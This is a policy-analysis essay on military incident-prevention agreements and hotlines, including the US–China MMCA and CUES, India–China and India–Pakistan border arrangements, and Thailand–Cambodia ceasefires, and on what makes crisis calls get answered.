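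The two sides used the MMCA again once the crew and the aircraft were no longer at stake. Pedrozo records a special meeting on Guam in September 2001 and a working group in Beijing that December, which discussed the collision and an earlier confrontation. In that confrontation, on 23 March 2001, nine days before the collision, a Chinese frigate ordered the US survey ship *Bowditch* to leave China's EEZ. The two militaries then met for three days in April 2002 and, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002), "identified common ground and remaining differences". This was only the third annual meeting in the four years since the signing.

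Chinese pilots flew more safely after 2001, according to Pedrozo, who is otherwise harsh on China. The improvement is hard to credit to the meetings. Dennis Blair, who headed US Pacific Command at the time, attributes it in The Wire China to the affair itself, which he says taught Chinese leaders that reckless behaviour by junior people could put serious pressure on the government.

### The memoranda of 2014

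For years neither China nor the United States wanted rules like INCSEA's, and for much the same reason. China objected that such an agreement implied an adversarial relationship like that of the Cold War, according to a press report carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, said in 2011 that asking for separate rules "almost defines the type of relationship". He thought the ordinary collision regulations were enough.

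Two near misses weakened that position. In December 2013 the cruiser USS *Cowpens* veered sharply to avoid a Chinese warship in the South China Sea, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of a US Navy patrol plane, according to American accounts in Marine Link's *Despite Agreements, U.S.-China Naval Risks Linger* (2015). China said its pilot had kept a safe distance. The National Interest's *MOUs* credits the second incident with pushing Washington to seek results before a summit in Beijing that November. According to the report carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, both governments had by then recognised that they could not reconcile their readings of the law and could not let an accident derail relations.

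The defence ministries signed two memoranda. Under the one on notification, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), each side may voluntarily brief the other on defence white papers, strategies and major speeches. Each may also invite the other to observe an exercise, in writing and at least eight weeks ahead. Despite the memorandum's title, neither original annex requires notice of an exercise or a surveillance flight. The memorandum allows further annexes, and the White House said it wanted one on ballistic missile launches.

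The other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), deals with encounters. Its preamble refers to safety between "naval vessels and military aircraft of the two Sides" and repeats word for word the MMCA's disputed 1998 phrase about forces "operating in accordance with international law". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) added further annexes in September 2015. According to Marine Link, the additions ranged from radio frequencies for distress calls to behaviour that crews should avoid in a crisis.

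The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called the memorandum a step forward, but one unlikely to prevent some future incidents because it did not address the fundamental differences. The criticism is fair, but settling those differences was never a realistic aim. Pedrozo had warned two years earlier that China would use any such negotiation to demand stand-off distances, then fewer surveillance operations, and finally none. The United States got rules of behaviour and kept asserting its right to conduct surveillance in the EEZ.

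### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

The navies of the Western Pacific had meanwhile agreed on their own code, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). According to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou 2014), New Zealand first proposed such a code in 1994. China withheld its approval in 2012, arguing that the word "code" sounded legally binding and that a document in English did not suit its navy. It also asked the others to exclude territorial waters, arguing that a foreign warship would not enter Chinese waters by chance. The text that the navies approved at Qingdao in April 2014 neither excludes territorial waters nor states that the code applies there.

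The bilingual copy in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019) describes the code as voluntary and not legally binding, and its wording is mild. Captains should keep a safe distance, which they judge from visibility, traffic, the handling of both ships and similar factors. They may, but need not, tell each other their positions and intentions. The code lists aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another ship or aircraft among the actions that a prudent commander "might generally avoid". The working language is English unless the two crews agree on another.

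The code's definition of an unplanned encounter could support the argument that China made in 2012. The definition covers ships that meet "casually or unexpectedly", and ships making planned contact should use procedures agreed between their own authorities. A freedom of navigation patrol is planned, at least by the government that sends it, and the ship that shadows it has usually been waiting for it. A coastal state could therefore argue that the code does not apply, even without mentioning its territorial sea.

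Chinese officers have nonetheless said that navies should obey the code. In *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation by a scholar at China's National Defence University, Zhao (2014) promised that China would "strictly abide" by it and expected the same of every signatory. In one of his scenarios, one navy signals and takes safe measures but the other does not respond. An unnamed commentator in gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* said that China wanted to separate such a mechanism from territorial issues. These positions are compatible because China can tell its captains to follow the code while denying that it gives anyone permission to be in disputed waters.

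The question of whether the code applies in disputed waters came up in October 2015, when the destroyer USS *Lassen* sailed within the limits that China claims around artificial islands in the South China Sea. A Pentagon spokesman told Marine Link that the code covers unplanned encounters "regardless of any territorial claims". China's defence ministry declined to comment. Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, also read the 2014 memorandum as applying wherever the two militaries might meet, but she pointed out that it sets no consequences for violations.

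China's silence was probably useful to both navies. Had the ministry agreed with the Pentagon, it would have seemed to accept the patrol. Disagreeing would have told Chinese captains that the safety rules didn't apply where the danger was greatest. Two days after the *Lassen*'s passage, the two navies held high-level talks and agreed to keep using the protocols. A visit by Chinese ships to Florida the following month remained on schedule.

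The MMCA talks have continued on that basis. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the delegations at one later session reviewed unsafe incidents from the past year and the use of the 2014 memorandum. In a statement on another session, it said the talks "are not designed to resolve areas of disagreement". In November 2025, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate", according to Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025). The MMCA working group then met in Hawaii in May 2026.

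### Ships that the naval rules leave out

Since the early 2000s, most Chinese pressure on American ships has come from vessels outside the navy. Pedrozo links this change to China's legal claims. In 2002 China passed a law claiming the right to regulate all collection of marine data in its waters, and the ships confronting US survey vessels then increasingly came from the State Oceanographic Administration. Fisheries patrol boats took over when China began to argue in 2006 and 2007 that the Americans were harming its resources and marine environment. Neither the oceanographic administration nor the fisheries agency reported to the defence ministry, which signed the MMCA for China.

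On 8 March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed US surveillance ship, in China's EEZ. One was a naval intelligence ship, two belonged to the civilian agencies and two were commercial cargo ships. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing an emergency halt. Two months later fishing boats came within 90 feet of another unarmed US ship, the *Victorious*, whose crew turned a water hose on them. In the first incident, only the cargo ships did anything that INCSEA-style rules would prohibit, and such rules would not have applied to commercial ships.

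China uses fishing crews in this way as a maritime militia, part-time sailors who carry out tasks for the state. The international collision regulations still apply to them and to coastguard cutters, and China has a duty to make ships under its flag follow those regulations. But these crews have no shared signal code, and there is no meeting at which the other side can complain about them. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* calls this a main weakness of CUES, because most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement vessels.

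CUES may cover more vessels on paper than in practice. It applies to a "naval auxiliary", meaning a vessel that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial government service. In 2018 China placed its coastguard under the People's Armed Police, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Another navy could argue that Chinese coastguard cutters have been auxiliaries since then. China would be unlikely to agree, because using white-hulled ships to enforce Chinese law is a way of asserting that the water is Chinese. A privately owned trawler would qualify only if the armed forces had exclusive control of it.

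### Japan–China: what counts as notice

The radar incident of December 2025 happened well away from the Senkakus, in the kind of open water that seemed to suit the Japan–China mechanism best. Both governments accepted that the Japanese ship had received a short radio message about the flight training, but disagreed about whether it counted as notice.

CUES, which both navies approved, offers some guidance on that question. Under *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0*, national authorities should warn sailors and pilots of dangerous activities through the established broadcast and information systems. A call from one warship to another does not meet that standard, so Japan had the better argument if the flight training endangered aircraft. China could answer that the code is voluntary and that a captain may choose how much to tell another.

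The radar complaint is harder to fit under the code. A fighter's radar can search for aircraft as well as aim weapons at them, and the code mentions only fire-control radar. The code applies to "naval aircraft", a term that covers helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and drones without specifying which service must own them. The Chinese jets flew from a carrier and clearly qualify, but a strict reader might exclude Japan's fighters because they belong to its air force. An agreement for air encounters should cover military aircraft of any service, as the US–China memorandum does in its preamble.

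The incident also shows that solving the geographic problem does not prevent every disagreement. Neither government had to decide whether an approach to the Senkakus was lawful, yet they gave opposite accounts. A duty to notify would have helped more if it had specified the airspace, the hours, the type of activity and how to publish them.

### Philippines–China: a line between foreign ministries

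The Philippines and China mostly confront each other through civilian vessels. Pedrozo lists incidents from 2011 in which Chinese patrol boats threatened a Philippine survey ship near Reed Bank and Chinese forces fired warning shots near three Philippine fishing boats at Jackson Atoll. A line between defence ministries would not have covered much of this. In January 2023, during President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s visit to Beijing, the two countries instead agreed on a direct line between their foreign ministries for maritime matters.

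On 5 August 2023, Chinese coastguard ships fired water cannon at boats on their way to resupply a small Philippine garrison at Second Thomas Shoal. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs said that it tried for several hours to reach its Chinese counterpart on the new line and got no answer. The garrison lives on the *Sierra Madre*, a warship that the Philippines ran aground on the reef in 1999. China claims the shoal and regards the ship as an intrusion. The Philippines regards the shoal as part of its EEZ and continental shelf, a position that an international tribunal upheld in 2016 and that China rejects.

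The line connected the right ministries and had no obvious gap in scope. But the coastguard was carrying out China's policy of controlling what reached the ship, so a Chinese diplomat who answered could have done little except defend that policy. Chinese officials also did not answer on the first day of the Hainan affair in 2001, but they were dealing with an accident then, whereas the 2023 operation was going to plan.

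After a violent clash at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024, China and the Philippines reached a provisional understanding on resupply in July but did not publish it. China's Foreign Ministry said it would let humanitarian supplies through if the Philippines gave advance notice and the supplies were verified on site. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs called that description inaccurate and denied agreeing to either condition. Each position follows from that government's claim to the shoal, because asking China's permission to supply the Philippine outpost there would partly concede that it is on Chinese territory.

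The first supply run under the understanding nonetheless went through on 27 July. China said afterwards that it had received notice and had checked the cargo on site, while the Philippines said it had sought no permission and undergone no inspection. Both accounts could fit the same events if the two governments had exchanged information about the voyage, a Chinese ship had watched it from a distance, and only China regarded these steps as notice and verification.

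### What stopped the channels and what they survived

Disagreement about the law of the sea has not by itself ended any of these arrangements. American and Chinese officers have met under the MMCA for more than two decades without agreeing on surveillance in the EEZ, and Philippine supplies reached the *Sierra Madre* under terms that Manila and Beijing described in incompatible ways. Officials could attend a meeting or let a boat pass without endorsing the other side's claim.

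The channels failed when using them would have settled part of the dispute, as in April 2001, or when one government was deliberately applying pressure, as at Second Thomas Shoal in 2023. Political events unrelated to conduct at sea also interrupted them, and a better clause on geography would not have prevented this. Japan's purchase of the Senkakus halted the talks on its mechanism in 2012, and China suspended the MMCA meetings in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

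Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the MMCA as a model for talks on AI. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both see some value in taking part. The MMCA's record supports the advice on scope, since the agreement lasted partly because it left out the surveillance flights that China most wanted to discuss. But that omission also gave China a reason not to use the agreement in 2001.

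## Land boundary agreements without an agreed line

Soldiers on disputed land can dig in and stay, whereas a warship leaves disputed water within hours, so an agreement for a land border has to cover where troops remain after an encounter as well as how they behave during one. India and China, India and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia have all accepted rules of this kind without settling their boundaries. India and China have no agreed map of the line between their armies. India and Pakistan have a mapped line through most of Kashmir, but it stops short of the glaciers in the north. Thailand and Cambodia accept the same colonial-era treaties but use different maps to apply them.

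### India–China: four agreements

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and still dispute it. TRT Haber's *Çin ve Hindistan, sınır sorunların çözümü için yürütülen görüşmelerin yeni turunu yaptı* gives the border's length as 3,500 kilometres. China claims about 90,000 square kilometres in the east, which India governs as the state of Arunachal Pradesh. India claims 38,000 square kilometres in the west, the Aksai Chin plateau, which China holds. For now, the Line of Actual Control separates the two armies.

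India and China's *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993) commits both governments to respect the line of actual control and to resolve the boundary question peacefully. Soldiers who cross the line must pull back once the other side cautions them. The governments are to jointly check the parts of the line whose course they dispute "when necessary". The agreement's references to the line do not prejudice either side's position on the boundary, which allowed both governments to sign.

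The second agreement, of 29 November 1996, added numerical limits. Singh presents its text alongside that of the first in *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*. Neither army may hold exercises of more than a division, about 15,000 troops, close to the line. Combat aircraft must stay 10 kilometres away from it, and soldiers may not open fire or set off explosives within 2 kilometres. But under Article X, fully implementing some of these provisions depends on "a common understanding of the alignment of the line of actual control". The two sides promised to exchange maps of the whole line as soon as possible.

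Suppose India's map puts the line along a ridge, and China's puts it 7 kilometres further south. A Chinese patrol that walks south to China's line and an Indian patrol that walks north to India's would each be on its own side according to its own country's map, but 7 kilometres over the line according to the other's. If the two meet in between, each can caution the other under the 1993 agreement and expect it to withdraw.

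The distance limits in the 1996 agreement also fail without an agreed line. An Indian jet that keeps 10 kilometres south of the ridge is only 3 kilometres from the line on China's map. The two patrols, halfway between the two lines, are 3.5 kilometres from each, so the 2-kilometre ban on opening fire doesn't apply to them on either map. They would still have to obey the general promise not to use force.

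In 2000 India and China exchanged maps of the middle sector, the shortest and least contested part of their border. In 2002 their experts looked at each other's maps of the western sector but stopped there because the two versions differed too much. The governments have never exchanged maps of the eastern sector. A government that expects its map to become the basis for bargaining has good reason to draw the line in its own favor, much as states in Fearon's account have reason to exaggerate what they would fight for.

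In a speech in Beijing in May 2015, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked to restart the process and said it need not affect either side's claims. Huang Xilian, a Chinese foreign ministry official, replied the following month that the earlier attempt had run into difficulties and that China preferred a code of conduct. That preference wasn't unreasonable, given what had happened in 2002, but it left both China and India free to keep testing the line.

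The later agreements relied less on maps. Outlook India's *Confidence Building Measures* reproduces the 2005 protocol, which sets rules for soldiers who come face to face. They must stop and return to their bases, then inform their headquarters. They may not threaten force or leave marks on the ground. Both patrols can follow these rules whichever map is right, but the rules don't specify who may return the next day.

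The Border Defence Cooperation Agreement followed in October 2013, months after Chinese troops had camped for three weeks on the Depsang Plains in Ladakh, in the western sector. According to the text published by Indian Defence Review, neither army may follow the other's patrols in areas where the two have no common understanding of the line. This rule was an improvement because it applied exactly where the maps conflicted. The governments also agreed to consider a hotline between their military headquarters.

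### Galwan and the rule against firearms

In spring 2020 both armies moved large numbers of troops up to the line in Ladakh. Their corps commanders agreed on 6 June to start disengaging. According to India, its troops went to the Galwan Valley on 15 June to check whether the Chinese had removed a post there. China says Indian soldiers crossed the line and attacked the Chinese who came to negotiate. The two sides fought into the night with stones, iron rods and clubs, some studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and the following February China acknowledged that four of its own had died. These were the first deaths in fighting on this border since 1975.

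Neither army reportedly fired a shot at Galwan. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the troops there were armed but had followed a long-standing practice, under the 1996 and 2005 agreements, of not using firearms in face-offs.

The soldiers thus obeyed the specific rule about firearms but broke the general one about force. This may be because a gunshot is an unmistakable violation, while pushing can turn into beating without a clear moment when the rule is broken. The firearms rule probably saved lives, since rifles and machine guns at that range would have killed many more people. But fear of a war between two nuclear powers also gave both sides a reason not to shoot, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the agreements. Some soldiers also seem to have prepared for a fight that the rule did not cover, since they had clubs.

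India then let commanders authorise firearms in exceptional circumstances. On 7 September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots near Pangong Lake, the first shots on the border in 45 years, and each government blamed the other. Restraint seems to have returned after that. In December 2022 troops fought hand to hand at Yangtse in Arunachal Pradesh. The Indian Army said both sides had minor injuries and disengaged at once (The Arunachal Times, *Singh gives statement on Yangtse; China says Sino-India border situation ‘generally stable’*, 2022). The local Indian commander then met his Chinese counterpart face to face at the border, in what is called a flag meeting.

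### No-patrol areas and the arrangement of October 2024

After the Galwan clash, the armies pulled back place by place from several points in Ladakh, including Galwan and Pangong Lake, between July 2020 and September 2022. They created temporary zones where neither side patrols. For each zone, commanders had to agree only on where their own troops would stop.

The zones have kept patrols apart, but many Indians object that they lie largely on land where Indian soldiers used to patrol. In a January 2023 paper, P. D. Nitya, then police chief of Leh in Ladakh, counted 65 patrolling points in the area and wrote that Indian forces were no longer present at 26 of them. Some of those losses date from before 2020, but a temporary zone with no end date can become the new status quo.

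Depsang and Demchok were the last two friction points in Ladakh. In October 2024, days before Modi met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Russia, India and China announced a patrolling arrangement for both places but did not publish it. According to Indian press reports at the time, the armies would limit the size of patrols and tell each other about them in advance, so that both could visit the same ground on different days. The arrangement did not reopen the earlier no-patrol zones.

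Indian and Chinese troops had pulled back from the friction points by November 2024, according to The Indian Express' *Making progress on normal ties after border peace*, but an estimated 50,000 on each side remained deployed further back. Business Standard's *India, China hold 'constructive' talks on LAC border situation in Ladakh* reported that officials from both countries met in Beijing in May 2026 and expressed satisfaction with the calm along the border.

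The next standoff began in late July 2026 at the other end of the border, where Chinese and Indian troops have faced each other since, near Asaphila and Taksing in Arunachal Pradesh. Chinese soldiers reportedly pitched tents 6 to 7 kilometres inside India's version of the line, according to The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off* (2026). China has controlled the nearby village of Longju since 1959, but it lies inside India's claim line, and India named it on an official map in August.

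Indian officials were slow to discuss the standoff in public. Earlier in the year, the army had dismissed reports of Chinese camps in the state as "incorrect and without any basis" (The Free Press Journal, *India-China Face-Off Continues In Arunachal Pradesh*, 2026). On 22 October the head of India's border police, Shatrujeet Kapur, confirmed that face-offs were continuing at several places. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman said that trouble arises when Chinese forces diverge from "established patrolling patterns" (Jacob, *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation*, 2026).

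Commanders could in principle judge a patrol by comparing it with earlier patrols instead of checking it against a map. But the two governments have published no common record of past patrols. A patrol that goes further than usual and meets no resistance also sets a precedent for the next one.

On 25 August 2026, senior Indian and Chinese negotiators agreed on two more military hotlines and two more places for generals to meet. They also discussed ways to improve understanding of the line "in appropriate areas", according to The Indian Express' *India, China to advance boundary talks for ‘early harvest’* (2026). Nearly thirty years earlier, their governments had promised to exchange maps of the whole line. An expert group will discuss marking parts of the boundary, but it must first agree on its terms of reference. The Chinese text in Wallstreetcn's *中印边界问题特别代表第25次会晤达成8点成果共识* (2026) makes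 the same points and doesn't identify the areas either.

The new hotlines will probably run to Indian army command headquarters in Lucknow and Kolkata, according to The Indian Express' *Days after Doval-Wang talks in Beijing* (2026). Officers there can move more troops than a local commander can, but because both cities are far from the border, they have to rely on his account of where a patrol was standing.

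The Tribune's *India and China hold 2 Corps Commander-level talks* (2026) reported that corps commanders met on 6 September at Wacha, on the Indian side of the line, and the next day at Damai, on the Chinese side. Because they took turns hosting, neither general seemed to be reporting to the other. The New Indian Express' *India, China hold second round of Corps Commander talks* reported that a second round in November lasted nearly ten days, with a short break. It aimed to set rules for how patrols should deal with each other, which the 2005 and 2013 agreements had already done. Bhattacharjya (2026), in *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*, quoted the assessment on 23 November that "De-escalation was visible". Neither side has reported violence, but most of these accounts rely mainly on Indian defence sources, and China has said much less.

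### India–Pakistan: a mapped line that runs out

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947. Their Line of Control, roughly 740 kilometres long, developed from a 1949 ceasefire line. Officers from both armies adjusted it after the 1971 war and signed maps of it in December 1972, so the armies can usually agree which side of the line a post is on. They have still shelled each other across it for years at a time.

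The mapped line ends at point NJ9842. The 1949 text describes the rest only as continuing "thence north to the glaciers", because nobody then expected to station soldiers there. Pakistan draws the missing part north-east to the Karakoram Pass, which would put the Siachen Glacier on the Pakistani side. India draws it along the Saltoro Ridge, west of the glacier, and Indian troops occupied the ridge in April 1984. Cold, altitude and avalanches have since killed more soldiers there than fighting has.

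Both governments have discussed withdrawing their forces from the heights. India wants to record the present positions on a map first, so that Pakistan can't occupy the ridge after India withdraws. Pakistan fears that such a record would lend legal weight to what it regards as an illegal occupation. Even with a without-prejudice clause, Pakistan would still have signed a map showing India on the ridge.

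The two armies also have a telephone line between their directors general of military operations (DGMOs), the officers who run operations at each army's headquarters. They set it up after the 1971 war and agreed in December 1990 to use it every week, even if only for routine information. Staff officers make most of these calls. Because the calls are routine, neither side has to explain why it is calling, and both know the line works before they need it.

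The DGMOs' ceasefire of November 2003 shows that two sides can stop firing without agreeing on a complete map. Pakistan announced that its troops would stop firing along the Line of Control, and India proposed including Siachen. The ceasefire began at midnight on 25 November, and firing stopped even on the glacier. An order to stop shooting applies to soldiers wherever they are, so nobody had to decide where the line ran beyond NJ9842. However, the governments signed no document, and the ceasefire broke down over the following years.

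On 25 February 2021, the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations issued a joint statement renewing their ceasefire "along the Line of Control and all other sectors". The phrase "all other sectors" avoided a dispute over names, because India calls the border south of the Line of Control an international boundary, while Pakistan calls the part next to Jammu a working boundary. The statement also said the armies would use the hotline and flag meetings to deal with any misunderstanding. Both sides reported far fewer violations afterwards, by their own counts.

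In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May Indian forces struck what India called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's Director General of Military Operations, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who turned him down and promised a severe response. Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks followed.

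On 10 May, Major General Kashif Abdullah, the Pakistani DGMO, called Ghai on the hotline at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. They did not need a map to agree to this. Each government accused the other of violations that night, but the fighting did not resume. The two officers spoke again on 12 May.

Their governments have disagreed about almost everything else concerning that call:

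- India points out that Pakistan rang first. Pakistan's military spokesman said that his country had never asked for a ceasefire, and that India had sought one days earlier.
- President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and credited American mediation. Pakistan thanked him. India said that the two armies had arranged it directly.
- US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two countries would begin talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. Pakistan welcomed the idea of talks, but India said that it had agreed only to stop the fighting.
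- Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told parliament that the ceasefire ran until 18 May. The Indian Army said that it had no expiry date.

Only the last disagreement could have directly restarted the fighting, and the Indian Army's statement dealt with it. The others affected how each government explained the outcome at home. A short joint text might have removed some of them, but agreeing on who had asked and who had mediated would have taken longer than the 85 minutes between the call and the ceasefire. The DGMOs could also agree quickly because both governments had already decided to stop fighting.

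### Thailand–Cambodia: two maps and three ceasefires

Thailand and Cambodia share an 817-kilometre border. Siam, as Thailand was then called, and France, the colonial power in Cambodia, settled it in treaties of 1904 and 1907. Cambodia relies on the 1:200,000 maps that French surveyors drew, while Thailand uses its own 1:50,000 maps. Cambodia's information minister calls the Thai maps unilateral in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodian Minister Urges Thailand to Honour Ceasefire Joint Statement* (2026).

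A pen line half a millimetre wide covers 100 metres of ground on the French maps and 25 metres on the Thai maps, so a soldier trying to find the border would prefer the Thai maps. The two sets of maps also differ in where they place the border. The 1904 treaty made the border follow the watershed in many places, and the French line sometimes departs from the watershed that Thai surveyors found.

In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the disputed temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia. In 2013 it confirmed that Cambodia also owns the promontory on which the temple stands. As Chiang Rai Times' *Thailand-Cambodia Conflict* (2026) explains, the rulings did not settle other parts of the border.

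In June 2000, Thailand and Cambodia signed a memorandum that gave a Joint Boundary Commission the task of surveying and marking their land border. Until the commission finished, neither side was allowed to carry out work that would change the frontier zone. The rule left ownership undecided, but soldiers and villagers kept building, and the surveyors made slow progress. Marker 72, near the coast, has disappeared, leaving about 286,000 square metres (roughly 40 football pitches) in dispute around that stretch, according to a Thai marine commander in The Nation's *Thailand to tear up MOU 44 as Hun Sen blocks border reset* (2026).

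A confidential call between leaders is politically risky because either side can disclose it. A Cambodian soldier died in a brief exchange of fire on 28 May 2025. On 15 June, Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, telephoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader and still its most powerful politician. She spoke to him as a family friend and criticised a Thai army commander. Hun Sen had recorded the call, and the recording became public within days. Thailand's Constitutional Court suspended Paetongtarn in July and removed her from office in August.

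Heavy fighting between Thailand and Cambodia began on 24 July, and each government accused the other of starting it. They agreed on a ceasefire in Malaysia on 28 July, after Trump had threatened to stop trade talks with both. In a declaration on 26 October, they promised to withdraw heavy weapons, clear mines and admit observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Thailand suspended the declaration about two weeks later, after a mine injured Thai soldiers. Thailand said Cambodia had laid new mines, while Cambodia said the mines dated from its civil war. Fighting resumed in December and ended with another ceasefire on 27 December. The two rounds killed close to 150 people, according to The Standard's *Thailand scraps 25-year-old agreement with Cambodia on joint energy exploration*.

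The December statement told troops to stay where they were. Thailand emphasises this provision, as its spokesman on the conflict did in VOV's *Thái Lan tái khẳng định cam kết tuân thủ thỏa thuận* in November 2026. Cambodia says Thai forces were already holding Cambodian land when the statement was made. In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Information Minister* (2026), Cambodia's information minister argued that the statement "is not a boundary treaty" and cannot authorise them to stay. Both arguments have some force. An order to stop in place is the easiest to give in battle and the easiest for observers to check, but it favours whichever army advanced last unless the agreement also says when the troops must leave.

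The ceasefire has held through most of 2026, with sporadic incidents. Mesazhi's *Rreth 8 mijë civilë në Kamboxhia mbeten të zhvendosur* reports that in November Cambodia's defence ministry counted 7,873 people who could not return to their homes near one border checkpoint, and blamed Thai barbed wire and trenches. It also reports Thailand's reply that the barriers are security measures inside territory Thailand claims. Cambodia says it has sent 12 diplomatic notes asking for a meeting of the boundary commission and that Thailand has not answered them, according to a Thai-language report on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

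On 5 May, Thailand cancelled a separate 2001 memorandum on its overlapping maritime claims with Cambodia after five rounds of talks made no progress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Thailand scraps 2001 maritime territory deal with Cambodia after years of deadlock* (2026). Cambodia responded by starting compulsory conciliation under the law of the sea convention. Thailand usually insists on bilateral talks, but its foreign minister attended the first meeting in Singapore on 14 September, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Turns to UNCLOS to Address Maritime Boundary Issue with Thailand* (2026). The land border has no similar process that one side can start alone.

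### Weapons, local contact and distance

The most durable of these rules restrict what soldiers do with their weapons. Indian and Chinese patrols have mostly avoided firing for decades without agreeing where the boundary runs, and the 2003 ceasefire between India and Pakistan worked at Siachen because it also restricted firing without requiring an agreed line. The comparison with Thailand and Cambodia is imperfect because India, China and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, which give them an extra reason for restraint. The Thai–Cambodian promise to withdraw heavy weapons lasted only about two weeks before Thailand suspended it.

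Contact between commanders helps end small encounters. DNA's *Why do India-China patrol encounters take place in these areas* reports that defence sources told the Indian news outlet India Today that flag meetings and hotlines keep face-offs like those near Taksing from growing. But a local commander usually can't order a withdrawal that his government would regard as giving up land. Local officers met several times over Taksing before the corps commanders took over, and the standoff continued after the corps commanders met. The DGMOs could end four days of fighting in one call because each spoke for his whole army and neither had to move a post.

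No-patrol areas reduce the number of encounters. They also show that armies can agree on a few coordinates in one valley when they can't agree on a map of the whole border. Whichever side patrolled or grazed animals there before loses access, so a zone should have a review date and a record of earlier patrols. The arrangement reported for Depsang and Demchok is better in this respect because the armies take turns patrolling and neither gives up access.

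Joint work on the boundary itself has achieved the least. Pema Khandu, the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh, said that Chinese transgressions continue "as the border is not defined", according to Pratidin Time's *Arunachal*. Yet each government has a stake in where the line is drawn, and any of them can delay a commission with little harm to itself. The 1996 agreement mistakenly measured its safety distances from a line that the parties had not yet defined. A ban on opening fire within 2 kilometres of the other side's troops would have applied anywhere on either map.

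## Getting a call answered during a crisis

The Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs were able to stop four days of fighting by telephone partly because their offices already spoke every week. The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. But in several crises Chinese officials have ignored or declined American calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

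### The steps of a call

Suppose an American patrol plane and a Chinese fighter collide over the South China Sea at 3 p.m. on a summer Sunday in Beijing, 3 a.m. in Washington. The Pentagon first has to find out from a nearby ship or the surviving crew, who report to a regional headquarters, which reports to Hawaii. Early reports are often wrong. A short list of facts that justify a call, such as the time, the position and whether anyone is missing, lets a duty officer call before anyone knows the cause.

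Someone then needs the authority to call. If only the defence secretary has it, his staff must wake him and probably clear the message with the White House and the State Department. A written trigger, such as any collision or death, would let the officer on shift make the call and leave questions of blame to superiors.

The Defense Telephone Link seems weakest at connecting calls. Setting one up requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. A request made immediately would therefore lead to a call on Tuesday afternoon, Beijing time. By comparison, the Black Sea confrontation of 1988 was over about two hours after the first Soviet warning. Two days' notice gives ministers time to arrange an agenda and interpreters, but it is too long when a state needs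 to tell a rival that an aircraft approaching its coast is looking for survivors.

Operators in Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages over their hotline every hour since 1963, so they can find faults before a crisis. The original cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a back-up. The back-up mattered because a Finnish farmer once ploughed up the cable. The two governments agreed to add satellite links in 1971.

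Each side on that link writes in its own language, and the receiving end translates. Text takes longer than speech, but nobody has to interpret a frightened or angry official in real time. A prepared form with numbered fields is even safer. The American and Soviet navies adopted a similar signal code in 1974. In 2001 the United States and China spent days on the wording of an apology. Neither side could mistake a form for an apology if it gave only a position, a time and a request for help.

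The caller also needs to reach the right person. China's defence minister, unlike the US defence secretary, is not in the chain of command. Chinese forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the minister mainly handles relations with other militaries. In 2021 the Pentagon reportedly asked several times for a call with one of the commission's vice-chairmen, and China held that the minister was the proper counterpart. The minister's post can also be vacant, as it was after China dismissed Li Shangfu in October 2023 and named no successor until late December. A channel should therefore connect offices that always have someone on duty. The US and Soviet governments set up such offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in 1988 to exchange notifications about missiles and arms control.

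McNamara, the US defence secretary during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, recalled that the American end of the hotline was in the Pentagon when the Soviet premier's first message arrived. The duty officer rang him because nobody had arranged a connection to the White House. The hotline worked well enough after that. According to The Watch, the United States used it that year to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have misread.

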